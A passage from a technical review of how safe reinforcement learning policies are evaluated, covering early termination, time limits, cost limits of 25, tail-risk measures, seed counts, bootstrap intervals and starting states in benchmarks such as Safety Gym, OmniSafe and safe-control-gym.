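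Ending the episode at the first violation also changes what the return measures. The PPO agents that had stored the corrected action lost almost two thirds of their return when the filter was removed, but they earned 4.3 points per step with the filter and 4.7 without it, so the whole drop came from falling sooner. Since every violation ends a pendulum episode, the average length of 65 steps without the filter also means that at least 68% of those episodes contained a violation.

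Many walking and hopping tasks have a similar constant, called an alive bonus. If episodes continue after a fall, a robot lying on the ground keeps collecting it. Sun, Xu and colleagues removed the bonus in training when they compared learning with and without early endings, because it would have added 1,000 points to every unstopped episode for two of their robots and 5,000 for a third. Returns from stopped and continued tests are not comparable without such an adjustment.

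### The early-terminated Markov decision process

Stopping can also be a training method in its own right. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one by ending the episode when the policy exceeds its cost limit. (This is a different team from the one behind S-3PO.) The construction works as follows:

1. Keep a running total $b_t$ of the cost in the episode.
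2. While $b_t$ is at or below the limit $C$, leave the rewards and the motion of the system unchanged.
3. Once $b_t$ exceeds $C$, move the system to an absorbing state, from which it can't leave, and give a final reward $r_e$.

Sun and colleagues prove that if the final reward $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy in the new problem is also the best policy in the constrained one. A policy that respects the limit earns the same return in both problems, while one that breaks it earns only what it collects up to that point, plus $r_e$, in the new problem. If the best compliant policy earns 10 points and some other policy can collect 18 before it breaks the limit, $r_e$ has to be below −8. If $r_e$ were zero, the best policy would collect the 18 points and then end the episode by breaking the limit.

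The proof assumes a system without randomness, in which a policy always has the same cost from a given starting state. With randomness, a policy can meet a limit on the average cost and still exceed that limit in some episodes. Early termination would cut those episodes short.

In their experiments on two Safety Gym tasks with limits of 25 and 50, Sun and colleagues used a stricter version that ends the episode at the first cost. On a navigation task with a car, this gave a lower cost and a higher reward than letting the policy observe how much of its budget and time remained. The drawback, which they call limited state visitation, is that an agent whose episodes end at every violation visits only a small region of the state space, much like an agent behind a filter. They therefore give the policy a learned summary of its recent steps, which helps it generalise to states it hasn't seen. On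 the hard version of a maze with lava, this method succeeded in 8 of 10 cases, compared with 2 of 10 for the standard algorithm TD3.

With three simulated robots that had to move forward without falling, neither method learned to move unless episodes ended at a fall. The drone showed the opposite result. Sun and colleagues' distinction between loose and tight constraints could explain the difference. A constraint is loose if the best unconstrained policy already satisfies it. The ban on falling is loose because a robot rewarded for running far gains nothing by falling, so ending the episode at a fall removes only useless experience. The drone's position limits were tight, so ending the episode removed experience it needed to track the path. Early termination also worked in the maze, where the constraint was tight, but there the robot could reach its goal without touching the lava.

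### Time limits

An episode that ends at its time limit hasn't failed. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on the standard interface that Safety-Gymnasium extends, therefore separates termination, which depends on the state, from truncation, which depends on the clock. The difference matters when a learning algorithm estimates how good a state is. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the target for that estimate when the time limit is only a convenience of training:

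$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state. Suppose each step earns 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, so a state from which the policy could go on forever is worth 100. At a time limit, the correct target is $1+0.99\times100=100$. Code that treats every ending as a termination sets it to 1 and teaches the agent that a perfectly good state is almost worthless. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* gives this as a standard mistake.

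The training code of OmniSafe (2023) makes the distinction correctly, and after a termination it sets both future reward and future cost to zero. If a robot would go on speeding for another 300 steps, a fall that ends the episode avoids a cost of 300. Reducing cost can then favour falling, unless the lost reward outweighs the avoided cost.

Some tasks do end at a fixed time. Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent should then observe the time remaining, but they also show how such an agent can exploit the deadline. A hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended, which gained a little distance and incurred no penalty because the robot fell after the last step.

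A filter-off test can miss violations in the same way. If an episode is cut off at step 250 while a drone is flying at full speed towards a wall, the test records no violation. Running the training filter in shadow mode can detect such cases by checking whether a safe plan still exists from the final state of each truncated episode.

A longer test also makes rare violations easier to detect. A policy with a 0.0001 chance of violation per step completes 90% of 1,000-step episodes without a violation, but only 37% of 10,000-step episodes. The test can be longer than the training episodes. Pardo and colleagues trained a hopping robot in episodes of 200 steps, with the correct target at the time limit, and it could hop for at least a million steps.

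### Settings in the three suites

*Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of how environment design affects simulated walking, found that the handling of episode endings has an important effect on the final policy and its return. It adds that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented. The three suites handle episode endings differently, as do tasks within a suite.

In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, a violation doesn't end the episode. The episode normally runs to its time limit, though it can end early if the physics simulation becomes unstable or the software finds no room for a new target, which should be rare. Most of the velocity tasks also end the episode when the robot falls, a rule inherited from the standard locomotion environments. The fall itself adds no cost, but it prevents any further cost. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results,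 reports an average cost of 448 for one standard algorithm on the hopping robot. The robot may have broken the speed limit for about half of each full-length episode, or it may have broken it constantly and fallen after about 450 steps.

OmniSafe leaves the environment's rule for ending episodes in place for most algorithms, except PPOEarlyTerminated and TRPOEarlyTerminated, which Ji and colleagues base on Sun and colleagues' method. In their benchmark results, with a cost limit of 25, each of these two algorithms has a cost of exactly 25.00, with a spread of 0.00, on five of the eight navigation tasks. Policies from different seeds would be unlikely to agree this closely on their own, so the software probably cut off every episode when its cost reached 25.

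If so, the published cost doesn't show how these policies would do in a full episode. On one task, in which a car has to press the right buttons, PPOEarlyTerminated has a reward of 4.47 and a cost of 25.00. PPOLag, which adds an adjustable penalty for cost to PPO, has a reward of 0.33 and a cost of 55.5. PPOEarlyTerminated has the better figure on both measures, but it may have used up its whole cost budget in the first hundred steps, and the table doesn't include episode length.

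OmniSafe's Sauté algorithms let the episode continue after the policy has used up its safety budget, but replace the reward with zero or a negative number. The agent then sees states beyond the limit, which it would not see if the episode ended at the violation. But because it gets the same reward there whatever it does, it has no incentive to return to safety.

safe-control-gym has two switches, which researchers set in a task's configuration. `done_on_violation` ends the episode when the system breaks a constraint, and `done_on_out_of_bound` ends it when the state leaves a wider region around the task. With the first off and the second on, a drone that flies a few centimetres too wide completes its lap and gets a cost for every unsafe step, while a drone that tumbles out of the region has its count cut short. The worst policies may then have the fewest violations. For a filter-off test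 of policies that might collapse, this is the most misleading combination, and neither switch on its own is enough to identify it.

### What to report

The policy is frozen during a test, so stopping an episode doesn't affect anything before the stop. A researcher who lets episodes run can later cut each log at the first violation and get exactly the results of a stopped test, but a stopped test can't be extended afterwards to get the results of full episodes. If a violation is recoverable, it therefore makes sense to let the episode run and report both results. If it isn't, the test has to stop, and the most informative result is when each violation occurred.

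Let $\tau$ be the step of the first violation. The survival curve

$$S(t)=\Pr(\tau>t)$$

gives the share of episodes still free of violations after $t$ steps. Its final value $S(T)$ is the share with no violation at all, and its shape shows when the policy fails. A steep drop in the first 20 steps suggests that the policy can't handle some starting states. A steady decline suggests occasional mistakes throughout the task.

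The average time to the first violation is harder to report correctly, because some episodes have none. Leaving those episodes out makes the policy look worse. If the chance of violation is 0.001 per step, the true average is 1,000 steps, but the average among episodes with a violation in the first 1,000 steps is 418. Counting the others as violations at step 1,000 gives 632, which is also too low. The median avoids this problem if at least half of the episodes contain a violation. Otherwise, the curve is a better summary.

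Episodes that end for other reasons need similar care. Suppose 10 of 100 episodes have their first violation at step 50, another 30 end at step 100 because the robot falls, and 12 of the remaining 60 have their first violation at step 200. Counting 22 violations in 100 episodes gives a survival of 78%. But the 30 robots that fell never faced the danger at step 200. The standard correction, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the survival rates among the episodes still running at each point:

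$$\Bigl(1-\tfrac{10}{100}\Bigr)\Bigl(1-\tfrac{12}{60}\Bigr)=0.72 .$$

This assumes that the robots that fell would otherwise have been as safe as the rest, which is doubtful if robots that are prone to falling are also more likely to behave unsafely. Reporting the number of falls lets readers judge how much this assumption could affect the result.

For episodes that run on, the cost after the first violation completes the picture. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step,

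$$\text{average cost}=\Pr(\tau\le T)\times\bigl(1+\text{average later cost in episodes with a violation}\bigr).$$

For Policy A in the earlier comparison, this is $0.39\times110=43$, and for Policy B it is $0.86\times11.4=10$. The first factor measures how often a policy violates the constraint, and the second measures how poorly it recovers. Episodes with an early violation have more time to accumulate cost, so counting cost over a fixed window, such as the 50 steps after the first violation in each episode, measures recovery more fairly.

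## Cost limits and the violations they allow

The cost limit determines whether an average cost of 10 or 43 counts as safe. In Safety Gym and its successors, researchers usually set the limit at 25. A policy with an average cost of 0 with its filter and 20 without it therefore passes even when the filter is removed, although the filter's designers meant to allow no violations.

### Where the limit of 25 comes from

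The cost limit of $d=25$ dates from OpenAI's original *Safety Gym* benchmark (2019). In the accompanying paper, Ray and colleagues trained every constrained algorithm with this limit in episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 per step. They deliberately left the limit out of the environments because they regard it as the system designer's choice.

Most later researchers kept the limit of 25 anyway. Ji and colleagues used it for their Safety-Gymnasium results, and OmniSafe's benchmark page lists it for all its safe algorithms. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses it on three suites, including tasks whose episodes differ in length.

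If the cost is binary, a limit of 25 allows violations in 2.5% of the steps of a 1,000-step episode and 10% of the steps of a 250-step episode. With other cost functions, the limit may not correspond to a number of unsafe steps. *Safe CoR* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method that learns partly from expert demonstrations, reports one set of policies with an average cost of 24.9 but only 0.21 constraint violations per episode. If the cost counted unsafe steps, each violation would have lasted about 119 steps on average. More likely, the robot also incurred some cost just for being near a hazard.

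How strict a limit of 25 is also depends on the task. In Ji and colleagues' results, PPO policies trained without regard for cost averaged about 48 when a simple robot drove to goals among hazards, so a policy had to roughly halve that to pass. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, the PPO cost was about 958, and passing required a 97% reduction. When a robot dog had to push a box, the PPO cost was about 33, so ordinary training nearly met the limit, and passing on that task is weak evidence that a policy internalised safety.

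Ray and colleagues argue for a threshold because they expect most safety requirements to have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for heat, noise or wear, where a little exposure does no harm, but much less plausible for collisions with people. A designer who builds a filter to prevent every violation has presumably decided that the saturation point is zero.

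### What an average conceals

Because costs can't be negative, an average cost limits how often large costs can occur:

$$\Pr(C\ge x)\le \frac{\mathbb E[C]}{x},$$

where $C$ is the cost of an episode. This is a loose restriction. With an average of 25, a policy can be unsafe for 25 steps in every episode, or for all 1,000 steps in 2.5% of episodes.

Suppose Policy A has a cost of 20 in each of 100 test episodes, while Policy B has a cost of 0 in 98 episodes and 1,000 in the other two:

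| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 20 | 20 |
| Episodes with any violation | 100% | 2% |
| 95th percentile of cost | 20 | 0 |
| 99th percentile of cost | 20 | 1,000 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 20 | 400 |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | 0% | 2% |

Which policy is safer depends on which of the stricter criteria is used. B is better if any violation could injure someone, because it has violations in far fewer episodes, while A is better if the system can tolerate short violations but not long ones. The two policies also need different fixes, because A behaves unsafely in every episode, whereas B usually behaves well but can't recover when something goes wrong.

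Percentiles can miss rare disasters. The 95th percentile for B is zero because its two bad episodes lie beyond it. The average over the worst episodes, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), includes them. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the formula

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Bigl\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb E\bigl[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

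With $\alpha=0.95$, this is the average of the worst 5%. For B, the minimum is at $\nu=0$, which gives $20/0.05=400$.

Papers define $\alpha$ in opposite ways. Ray and colleagues use it for the share of worst outcomes, so their $\alpha=0.05$ corresponds to 0.95 in the formula above. Sootla and colleagues trained a comparison method with $\alpha=0.01$ to approximate a constraint that must always hold. In their own formula, that value gives the average over the worst 99% of episodes, which is almost the plain average, so they presumably meant the worst 1%. Stating the share in words avoids this ambiguity.

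The total for an episode also doesn't show how the violations are spread over time. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected cost treats rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. They propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. If A's 20 unsafe steps are all isolated, A scores 1 and B scores 20. But if A's unsafe steps form a single run, both policies score 20, because this measure is also an average over episodes.

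### Almost-sure constraints

Sootla and colleagues require the cost to stay within the limit in every episode, with probability one:

$$\Pr\Bigl(\sum_t c_t\le d\Bigr)=1 .$$

This is called an almost-sure constraint, and the Sauté algorithms train policies to satisfy it.

They compared this approach with two methods that constrain only the average cost: constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to respect the limit at every update, and a Lagrangian method, which adds an adjustable penalty for cost. They tested policies from five seeds on 100 episodes each. In a double-pendulum balancing task with a cost budget of 40, both methods met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely between episodes. The policies had learned to favour task performance from some starting states and safety from others.

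In their Safety Gym experiments, the researchers set the budget at 20, the average cost of policies trained with no safety constraint, so such a policy would have met the average limit without learning anything about safety. CPO and the Lagrangian method reduced the average further, but their policies still regularly exceeded the budget in individual episodes. The Sauté policies exceeded it in only a few. Constraining the CVaR helped in these environments, but a significant number of episodes still went over budget.

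An almost-sure constraint with a positive budget still permits unsafe steps. Policy A would satisfy such a constraint with a limit of 25 if its cost were always 20, even though every episode would contain 20 unsafe steps. The average and almost-sure criteria are equivalent only at a limit of zero, because costs can't be negative and so average to zero only if they are zero with probability one. He et al. point out this equivalence. Only a limit of zero matches the guarantee of a perfect filter.

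### Conversions that change the verdict

Three common ways of rescaling costs can turn a pass into a failure, or the reverse, without any change in the policy's behaviour.

Ji and colleagues define the constraint using discounted cost, $\sum_t\gamma^t c_t$, while Ray and colleagues use an undiscounted sum. With $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that is unsafe at every step has a discounted cost of about 100. A discounted limit of 25 therefore allows a steady violation rate of 25%, or 250 unsafe steps in 1,000.

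Discounting makes late violations add very little to the total cost. A robot that behaves safely for 138 steps and then spends the remaining 862 in a hazard has a discounted cost just under 25. This is especially a problem in tests with the filter off, because a policy may start in familiar states and become unsafe only later. Discounting during training can also affect comparisons between methods. Sootla and colleagues did not discount cost for their own method, but the discount factor varied for the methods they compared it with.

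**Per-step thresholds.** Kwon and colleagues set a threshold of 0.025 per step for the goal task and define the constraint as

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Bigr]\le\frac{0.025}{1-\gamma}.$$

With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the right side of the constraint is 2.5, but the results table gives a limit of 25. The two limits agree if the policy incurs cost at a constant rate, since 0.025 per step gives a discounted cost of 2.5 and a total of 25 over a 1,000-step episode. They can disagree when the cost is uneven. Twenty unsafe steps at the start of an episode have a discounted cost of 18.2, which exceeds the discounted limit even though the total of 20 is within the limit of 25. A hundred unsafe steps at the end exceed the total limit but meet the discounted one, because their discounted cost is less than 0.01.

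Confusing the units causes a much larger error. If a researcher enters 0.025 in software that expects a total per episode, the limit allows one unsafe step every 40 episodes instead of 25 per episode.

Ji and colleagues divide each cost by the limit of 25 in their tables, so any value up to 1.00 passes. A policy with a cost of 20 appears as 0.80. If the limit were 10, the same policy would appear as 2.00, so normalised costs from papers with different limits are not comparable. Costs cannot be normalised this way when the limit is zero.

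Ray and colleagues normalise the excess over the limit instead:

$$\bar M=\frac{\max(0,\,J-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\,J_{\text{PPO}}-d)},$$

where $J$ is the policy's average cost, $J_{\text{PPO}}$ is the cost of an unconstrained PPO policy and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $J_{\text{PPO}}=50$ and $d=25$, policies with costs of 0 and 24 both score zero. If the limit drops to 5, the first still scores zero but the second scores 0.42. A table of these scores at a limit of 25 could hide nearly all the residual violations of a filter-trained policy.

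When the cost limit is zero, it doesn't matter whether cost is discounted, or whether it is measured per step or per episode, because a discounted sum, a total and a rate are all zero for exactly the same policies, as long as $\gamma$ is above zero.

### Policies trained for different limits

Suppose a policy trained with a safety filter has a cost of 12 when the filter is removed, and a Lagrangian policy trained with a cost limit of 25 has a cost of 25. The lower cost does not show that the first policy learned more about safety from the filter, because the second was trained only to keep its cost at or below 25.

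A Lagrangian method penalises cost with a weight $\lambda$, and its basic update is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\bar C-d)\bigr),$$

where $\bar C$ is the recent average cost and $\eta$ is a step size. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the algorithm library released with Safety-Gymnasium, describes an update of this kind after every training epoch. While the cost is above the limit, the penalty grows. Once the cost falls below the limit, the penalty shrinks and the policy can take more risks. If risk pays, the policy tends to settle near the limit. He and colleagues saw this when they set the limit at 0.5 and the cost fell to about 0.5.

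Hazra and colleagues' method, IP3O, rewards policies for staying below the limit, but this incentive fades quickly as the cost falls. If $x$ is the cost minus the limit, the slope of the penalty below the limit is $e^{x/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the incentive. With $\alpha=0.5$, the slope is 0.14 when the cost is 1 below the limit and less than 0.0001 when it is 5 below. If the limit is 25 and the code doesn't rescale the costs, the penalty encourages a policy to reduce its cost from 25 to 24 but gives it almost no incentive to go from 20 to zero.

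Training the comparison policy with several limits gives a fairer picture. Suppose the filter-trained policy has a return of 15 and a cost of 12 without its filter, and a Lagrangian method gives these results:

| Limit in training | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 25 |
| 10 | 16 | 10 |
| 0 | 9 | 1 |

Compared with the first row alone, training with the filter seems to have halved the violations and lowered the return by 3 points. The second row shows that the Lagrangian method can achieve a higher return and a lower cost than the filter-trained policy.

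Researchers also need to measure each comparison policy's cost, since it may be far from the training limit. In a Safety-Gymnasium task where a car drives to goals, methods that Ji and colleagues trained with a limit of 25 had costs from about 10 to 62. The highest was slightly above the cost of unconstrained PPO, which was 60.

Researchers can check a finished policy against several cost limits without retraining it. They plot the share of test episodes with a cost of at most $d$ for every value of $d$, so readers can look up the result for any limit they need. This share jumps from 0 to 100% at a cost of 20 for Policy A and is 98% at every limit from 0 to 999 for Policy B.

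Sauté policies take the budget as an input, so the same policy can be tested with different budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. They did about as well as policies trained for those budgets, although some episodes exceeded the budget. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within the limit more reliably.

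### Results at low and zero limits

Setting the cost limit to zero doesn't guarantee a policy without violations, as He and colleagues found with CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. They then tried negative limits, which no policy can satisfy. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but its return dropped sharply. The Lagrangian method behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

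They had more success with a cost that the robot incurs whenever it moves closer to a hazard. With this cost, the Lagrangian method came close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory return, while CPO reached zero quickly but again lost return. A binary cost gives no signal until a violation occurs, and a nearly safe policy has few violations to learn from. Training behind a filter makes this worse, unless a correction penalty or some other signal replaces the missing violations.

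More recently, Hazra and colleagues varied the limit for a simple robot and a car driving to goals. They report that their method satisfied the constraint over a range of limits, but show the results only as curves. In a separate experiment, they fixed the limit at 25 and varied $\alpha$. On two of the speed-limited robots, $\alpha=0.5$ gave the best compliance and a reasonable return, while $\alpha=0.1$ gave higher returns but frequent violations.

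In their 2026 multi-robot experiments, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin counted every episode with a collision, which is closer to a filter-off test with a cost limit of zero. Only the policies that had also learned to imitate the filter near collisions met that standard. With a binary cost and a limit of 25, even the soft actor-critic policies, which collided in 98.3% of episodes, would have passed if those episodes averaged 25 unsafe steps.

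## Training seeds, test episodes and starting states

The cost that a researcher compares with any cost limit is an estimate, and it is affected by chance in both training and testing. The training seed determines which policy a run produces, because it sets the network's initial weights and the actions the policy tries during training. The policy's cost then varies between test episodes because of the starting state and any noise in the environment. Running more test episodes averages out this variation, but not the variation between training seeds.

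### Why more episodes can't replace more seeds

Suppose the average cost varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, and the cost of a single policy varies between episodes with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$. With $S$ policies and $E$ test episodes for each, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{S\,E}} .$$

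For $\sigma_{\text{seed}}=15$ and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}=20$, this gives:

| Policies | Episodes for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.1 |

Testing ten policies for ten episodes each gives a much better estimate than testing one policy for 1,000 episodes, and it takes a tenth as many episodes. A researcher with one policy also can't detect the problem, because its episodes contain no information about other seeds. The standard error calculated from those 1,000 episodes alone is 0.6, which leaves out the variation between seeds.

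A long test of one policy is still the right test for a team about to deploy that policy, but it doesn't show how well the training method works.

### When only some seeds become dependent

Hamilton and colleagues tested ten agents per setting for 100 episodes each. They conclude that whether an agent comes to depend on its filter is a matter of chance, decided by the seed, and that other seeds would probably have made different agents dependent.

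Their conclusion is plausible, but their evidence, a larger standard deviation in the filter-off results, is weak. For a yes-or-no outcome such as docking, pooled over all episodes, the standard deviation is always $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. The 2D docking agents succeeded in 0.34 of episodes without the filter, which gives a standard deviation of 0.47, the published figure. Ten agents that each docked 34 times in 100 would produce it, and so would three that always docked, one that docked 40 times and six that never did. The spread of the returns also grew, from 0.39 to 15.39, but a single agent that speeds in only some episodes could cause that too.

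If dependence on the filter varies by seed, a study with few seeds can easily miss it. Suppose 30% of seeds yield a dependent policy. The chance that none of $S$ seeds yields one is $0.7^S$, which is 0.34 for three seeds, 0.17 for five and 0.03 for ten. If only 10% do, a researcher needs 29 seeds for a 95% chance of finding at least one dependent policy.

Even when a study includes dependent policies, its summary can hide them. Suppose that without the filter, seven policies each have an average cost of 2 and three each have an average of 75. The usual summary, the mean and standard deviation, would be 24 ± 35. The mean is just below a cost limit of 25, although no policy has a cost near 24 and three of the ten have costs three times the limit. A plot with one point per seed would show the two groups.

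OmniSafe's benchmark results probably contain cases like this. The OmniSafe paper (Ji and colleagues) reports the mean and standard deviation from "10 assessment iterations" on each task. Costs can't be negative, so the standard deviation of ten costs can be at most three times their mean, which happens when nine are zero. For FOCOPS, a constrained learning algorithm, the cost on a task where a car drives to goals is 31.66 ± 93.51, just short of that maximum. If the figures summarise ten values, nine of them averaged about 0.5 and the tenth was about 312. Constrained policy optimisation has a cost of 43.32 ± 14.35 on the same task. Both methods exceed the limit of 25 on average, but constrained policy optimisation seems to exceed it moderately most of the time, while FOCOPS seems to have exceeded it once by a very large amount. The table doesn't show whether that one failure came from a bad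 policy or a bad episode.

### What a clean test can rule out

A test with no violations doesn't prove that the violation rate is zero. If a policy violates a constraint in a share $p$ of episodes, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

since $-\ln 0.05\approx 3$. A hundred clean episodes are therefore compatible with a violation rate of 3%. The 300 collision-free episodes of Gadipudi and colleagues' best robot policies are compatible with 1%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes.

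Violations can be very rare, as in the pendulum results of Hamilton and colleagues. They trained soft actor-critic agents with the filter and no penalty, then tested them without the filter. The average episode length was 199.807 steps, with a standard deviation of 6.1001. A full episode lasts 200 steps, and a violation ends it early. Over 1,000 episodes, both figures are possible only if one episode ended after 7 steps and the other 999 ran to the end. Nine of the ten agents therefore had no violations in 100 episodes, and a study that had trained only one agent would probably have reported none.

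The bound assumes independent episodes. A deterministic policy in a noise-free simulator repeats the same run whenever it starts from the same state, so 100 episodes from ten starting states count as only ten.

The limit also applies only to the policies tested. If ten policies each complete 100 episodes without a violation, their average violation rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the limit for any one of them is still 3%. For a new policy trained with the same method, the sample size is the number of seeds. With $n=10$, the exact formula shows that up to 26% of seeds could produce policies that violate constraints often. With five seeds, the limit is 45%.

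### Resampling by seed, then by episode

When a test does find violations, the bootstrap gives a confidence interval by drawing repeatedly from the observed results. To respect both levels of chance, a researcher can:

1. draw $S$ policies at random from the $S$ in the study, allowing repeats;
2. for each policy drawn, draw $E$ of its test episodes, again allowing repeats;
3. calculate the average cost, or any other measure;
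4. repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Skipping the first step and drawing from the pooled episodes makes the interval far too narrow. If each of the ten policies with costs of 2 and 75 has the same cost in all 100 of its episodes, resampling the 1,000 pooled episodes gives an interval of about 22 to 26. Resampling by seed gives about 2 to 46, because the number of high-cost policies in a draw commonly ranges from zero to six.

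Resampling episodes as well as policies counts some of the testing noise twice, because that noise already affects each policy's average. With 100 episodes per policy the effect is negligible, and resampling only the policies works about as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), the origin of much current practice, uses a method close to this. It reduces each training run to one score, the average of 100 test episodes, and resamples the runs separately for each task.

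The bootstrap becomes unreliable with very few seeds. Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow with three runs. If none of five policies is dependent, every resample will also contain none, so the bootstrap interval for the share of dependent policies will run from zero to zero. The exact upper limit of 45% better reflects the uncertainty.

### Where the episodes start

For example, suppose a car drives towards a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ metres a second. The benchmark draws its starting speed evenly between 0 and 4 metres a second and its distance from the wall between 0 and 2 metres. The policy keeps its speed until it is 0.9 metres from the wall and then brakes fully, which is too late above 3 metres a second. With a perfect filter, the results are:

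| Starting states | Crashes with the filter | Crashes without it |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's default range | 27% | 36% |
| Only states the filter certifies as safe | 0% | 13% |
| Certified states with less than 0.2 metres to spare | 0% | 25% |

All three rows describe the same policy. With the default range, most crashes start from states where no driver could stop in time. Certified starts exclude those states, so the policy causes every remaining crash. Starts near the boundary leave less room for error and nearly double the crash rate from certified starts.

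Default starting states can also be too easy. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking task, the spacecraft starts at rest, far from its target, so it can't start above the speed limit. The pendulum starts within 0.8 radians of upright, inside its limit of 1 radian, to give the filter time to intervene.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found the certified starts for their drone tests by drawing random states and keeping those from which the filter could find a safe plan. This is a sensible way to exclude hopeless states, but it makes the test depend on the filter. An overcautious filter certifies only easy starts, which lowers the filter-off count, so results aren't comparable between tests that used different filters to choose the starts. Certified starts may also favour policies that began their training episodes in such states, as the filter-trained drones did.

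A researcher can get the first two rows of the table from a single test by using the default starts, recording which ones the filter certifies, and reporting results for all starts and for the certified ones. Starts near the boundary belong in a separate test, because averaging them with the others gives a rate that depends on the proportion of each. One good source of near-boundary starts is the states in which the filter intervened during a filter-on test. Starting the policy from those states with the filter off shows what would happen if the filter failed just when it was needed.

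The filter-on and filter-off tests should use the same starting states. Suppose the standard deviation of an episode's return is 40 points from the starting state and 5 points from everything else. The standard error of the difference in average return is then 5.7 points if each test uses its own 100 starts, and 0.7 if both use the same 100. The gain is smaller in practice, because the two runs diverge after the filter first intervenes. For costs, pairing episodes by start adds little precision if the filter-on cost is always zero. Otherwise, it also shows which starts lead to a violation even with the filter. A bootstrap of the difference should resample whole pairs.

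The starting states also have to match between methods. Hamilton and colleagues found published comparisons that had changed the starting states only for the safe agents, so the ordinary agents had to learn to handle a wider range of situations. Once they corrected this and other inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

### Random actions, checkpoints and layouts

Many policies output a probability distribution over actions. The software samples actions from this distribution during training, but it can use the mean action in a test. Suppose any action above 1 is unsafe and the policy's actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the mean is 0.8, a test of 1,000 steps has no unsafe steps with the mean action and about 23 with sampled actions. If the mean is 1.05, all 1,000 steps are unsafe with the mean action, compared with about 690 with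 sampled actions. The main result should use the rule the robot will use in deployment, and the filter-on test should use the same rule.

Training software also saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and reporting the one with the best test result makes the policy look safer than it is. If 20 checkpoints all have a true average cost of 20, and the test measures each with a standard error of 5, the lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 11 on average. Agarwal and colleagues show that this kind of selection can distort a comparison between CURL and DER, two algorithms that learn Atari games from little data. CURL appeared to beat DER, but CURL's published score came from a protocol that took a maximum, and DER scored far higher than CURL under that protocol. Researchers can avoid the problem by using the final checkpoint, or by choosing a checkpoint on one set of episodes and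 testing it on another.

Reusing the training layouts can also hide violations. A policy trained on a small, fixed set of layouts may have memorised safe routes through them without learning to avoid hazards in general. Testing on both the training layouts and new ones shows how much of its safety carries over. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal tasks, the target moves each time the robot reaches it, but the rest of the layout stays fixed for the episode. Ten episodes therefore cover only ten arrangements of hazards, however many targets the robot reaches.

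### Guidance and practice

When Agarwal and colleagues wrote their recommendations, three to ten runs per task were normal. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, they found that the median score was still substantially uncertain with 50 runs, although 20 or 30 were commonly thought to be enough. Since most researchers can't do that many runs, they recommend showing the uncertainty with bootstrap intervals and plots of the share of runs that exceed each score. They advise against simply labelling results significant or not significant.

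*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) follows this advice, citing the 2021 paper and reporting bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean along with averages and standard deviations.

The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend for summarising performance, is a poor choice for residual violations. It averages only the middle half of the runs, to limit the effect of extreme scores. If eight of ten policies have a cost of 2 and two have a cost of 75, the mean is 16.6 but the interquartile mean is 2, because it excludes the two policies that depend on their filter. For safety, it is more useful to plot all runs and report the worst seed or one of the tail measures that researchers apply to episode costs.

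Published safety results rest on fairly few seeds:

| Work | Trained policies per setting | Tests | Spread reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium paper | "over 3 seeds" | 10 evaluation iterations | No |
| OmniSafe paper | "multiple random seeds" | 10 evaluation iterations | Yes |
| Drone experiment in safe-control-gym | 5 | 100 starts per policy | Yes |
| Docking and pendulum study | 10 | 100 episodes per policy | Yes |

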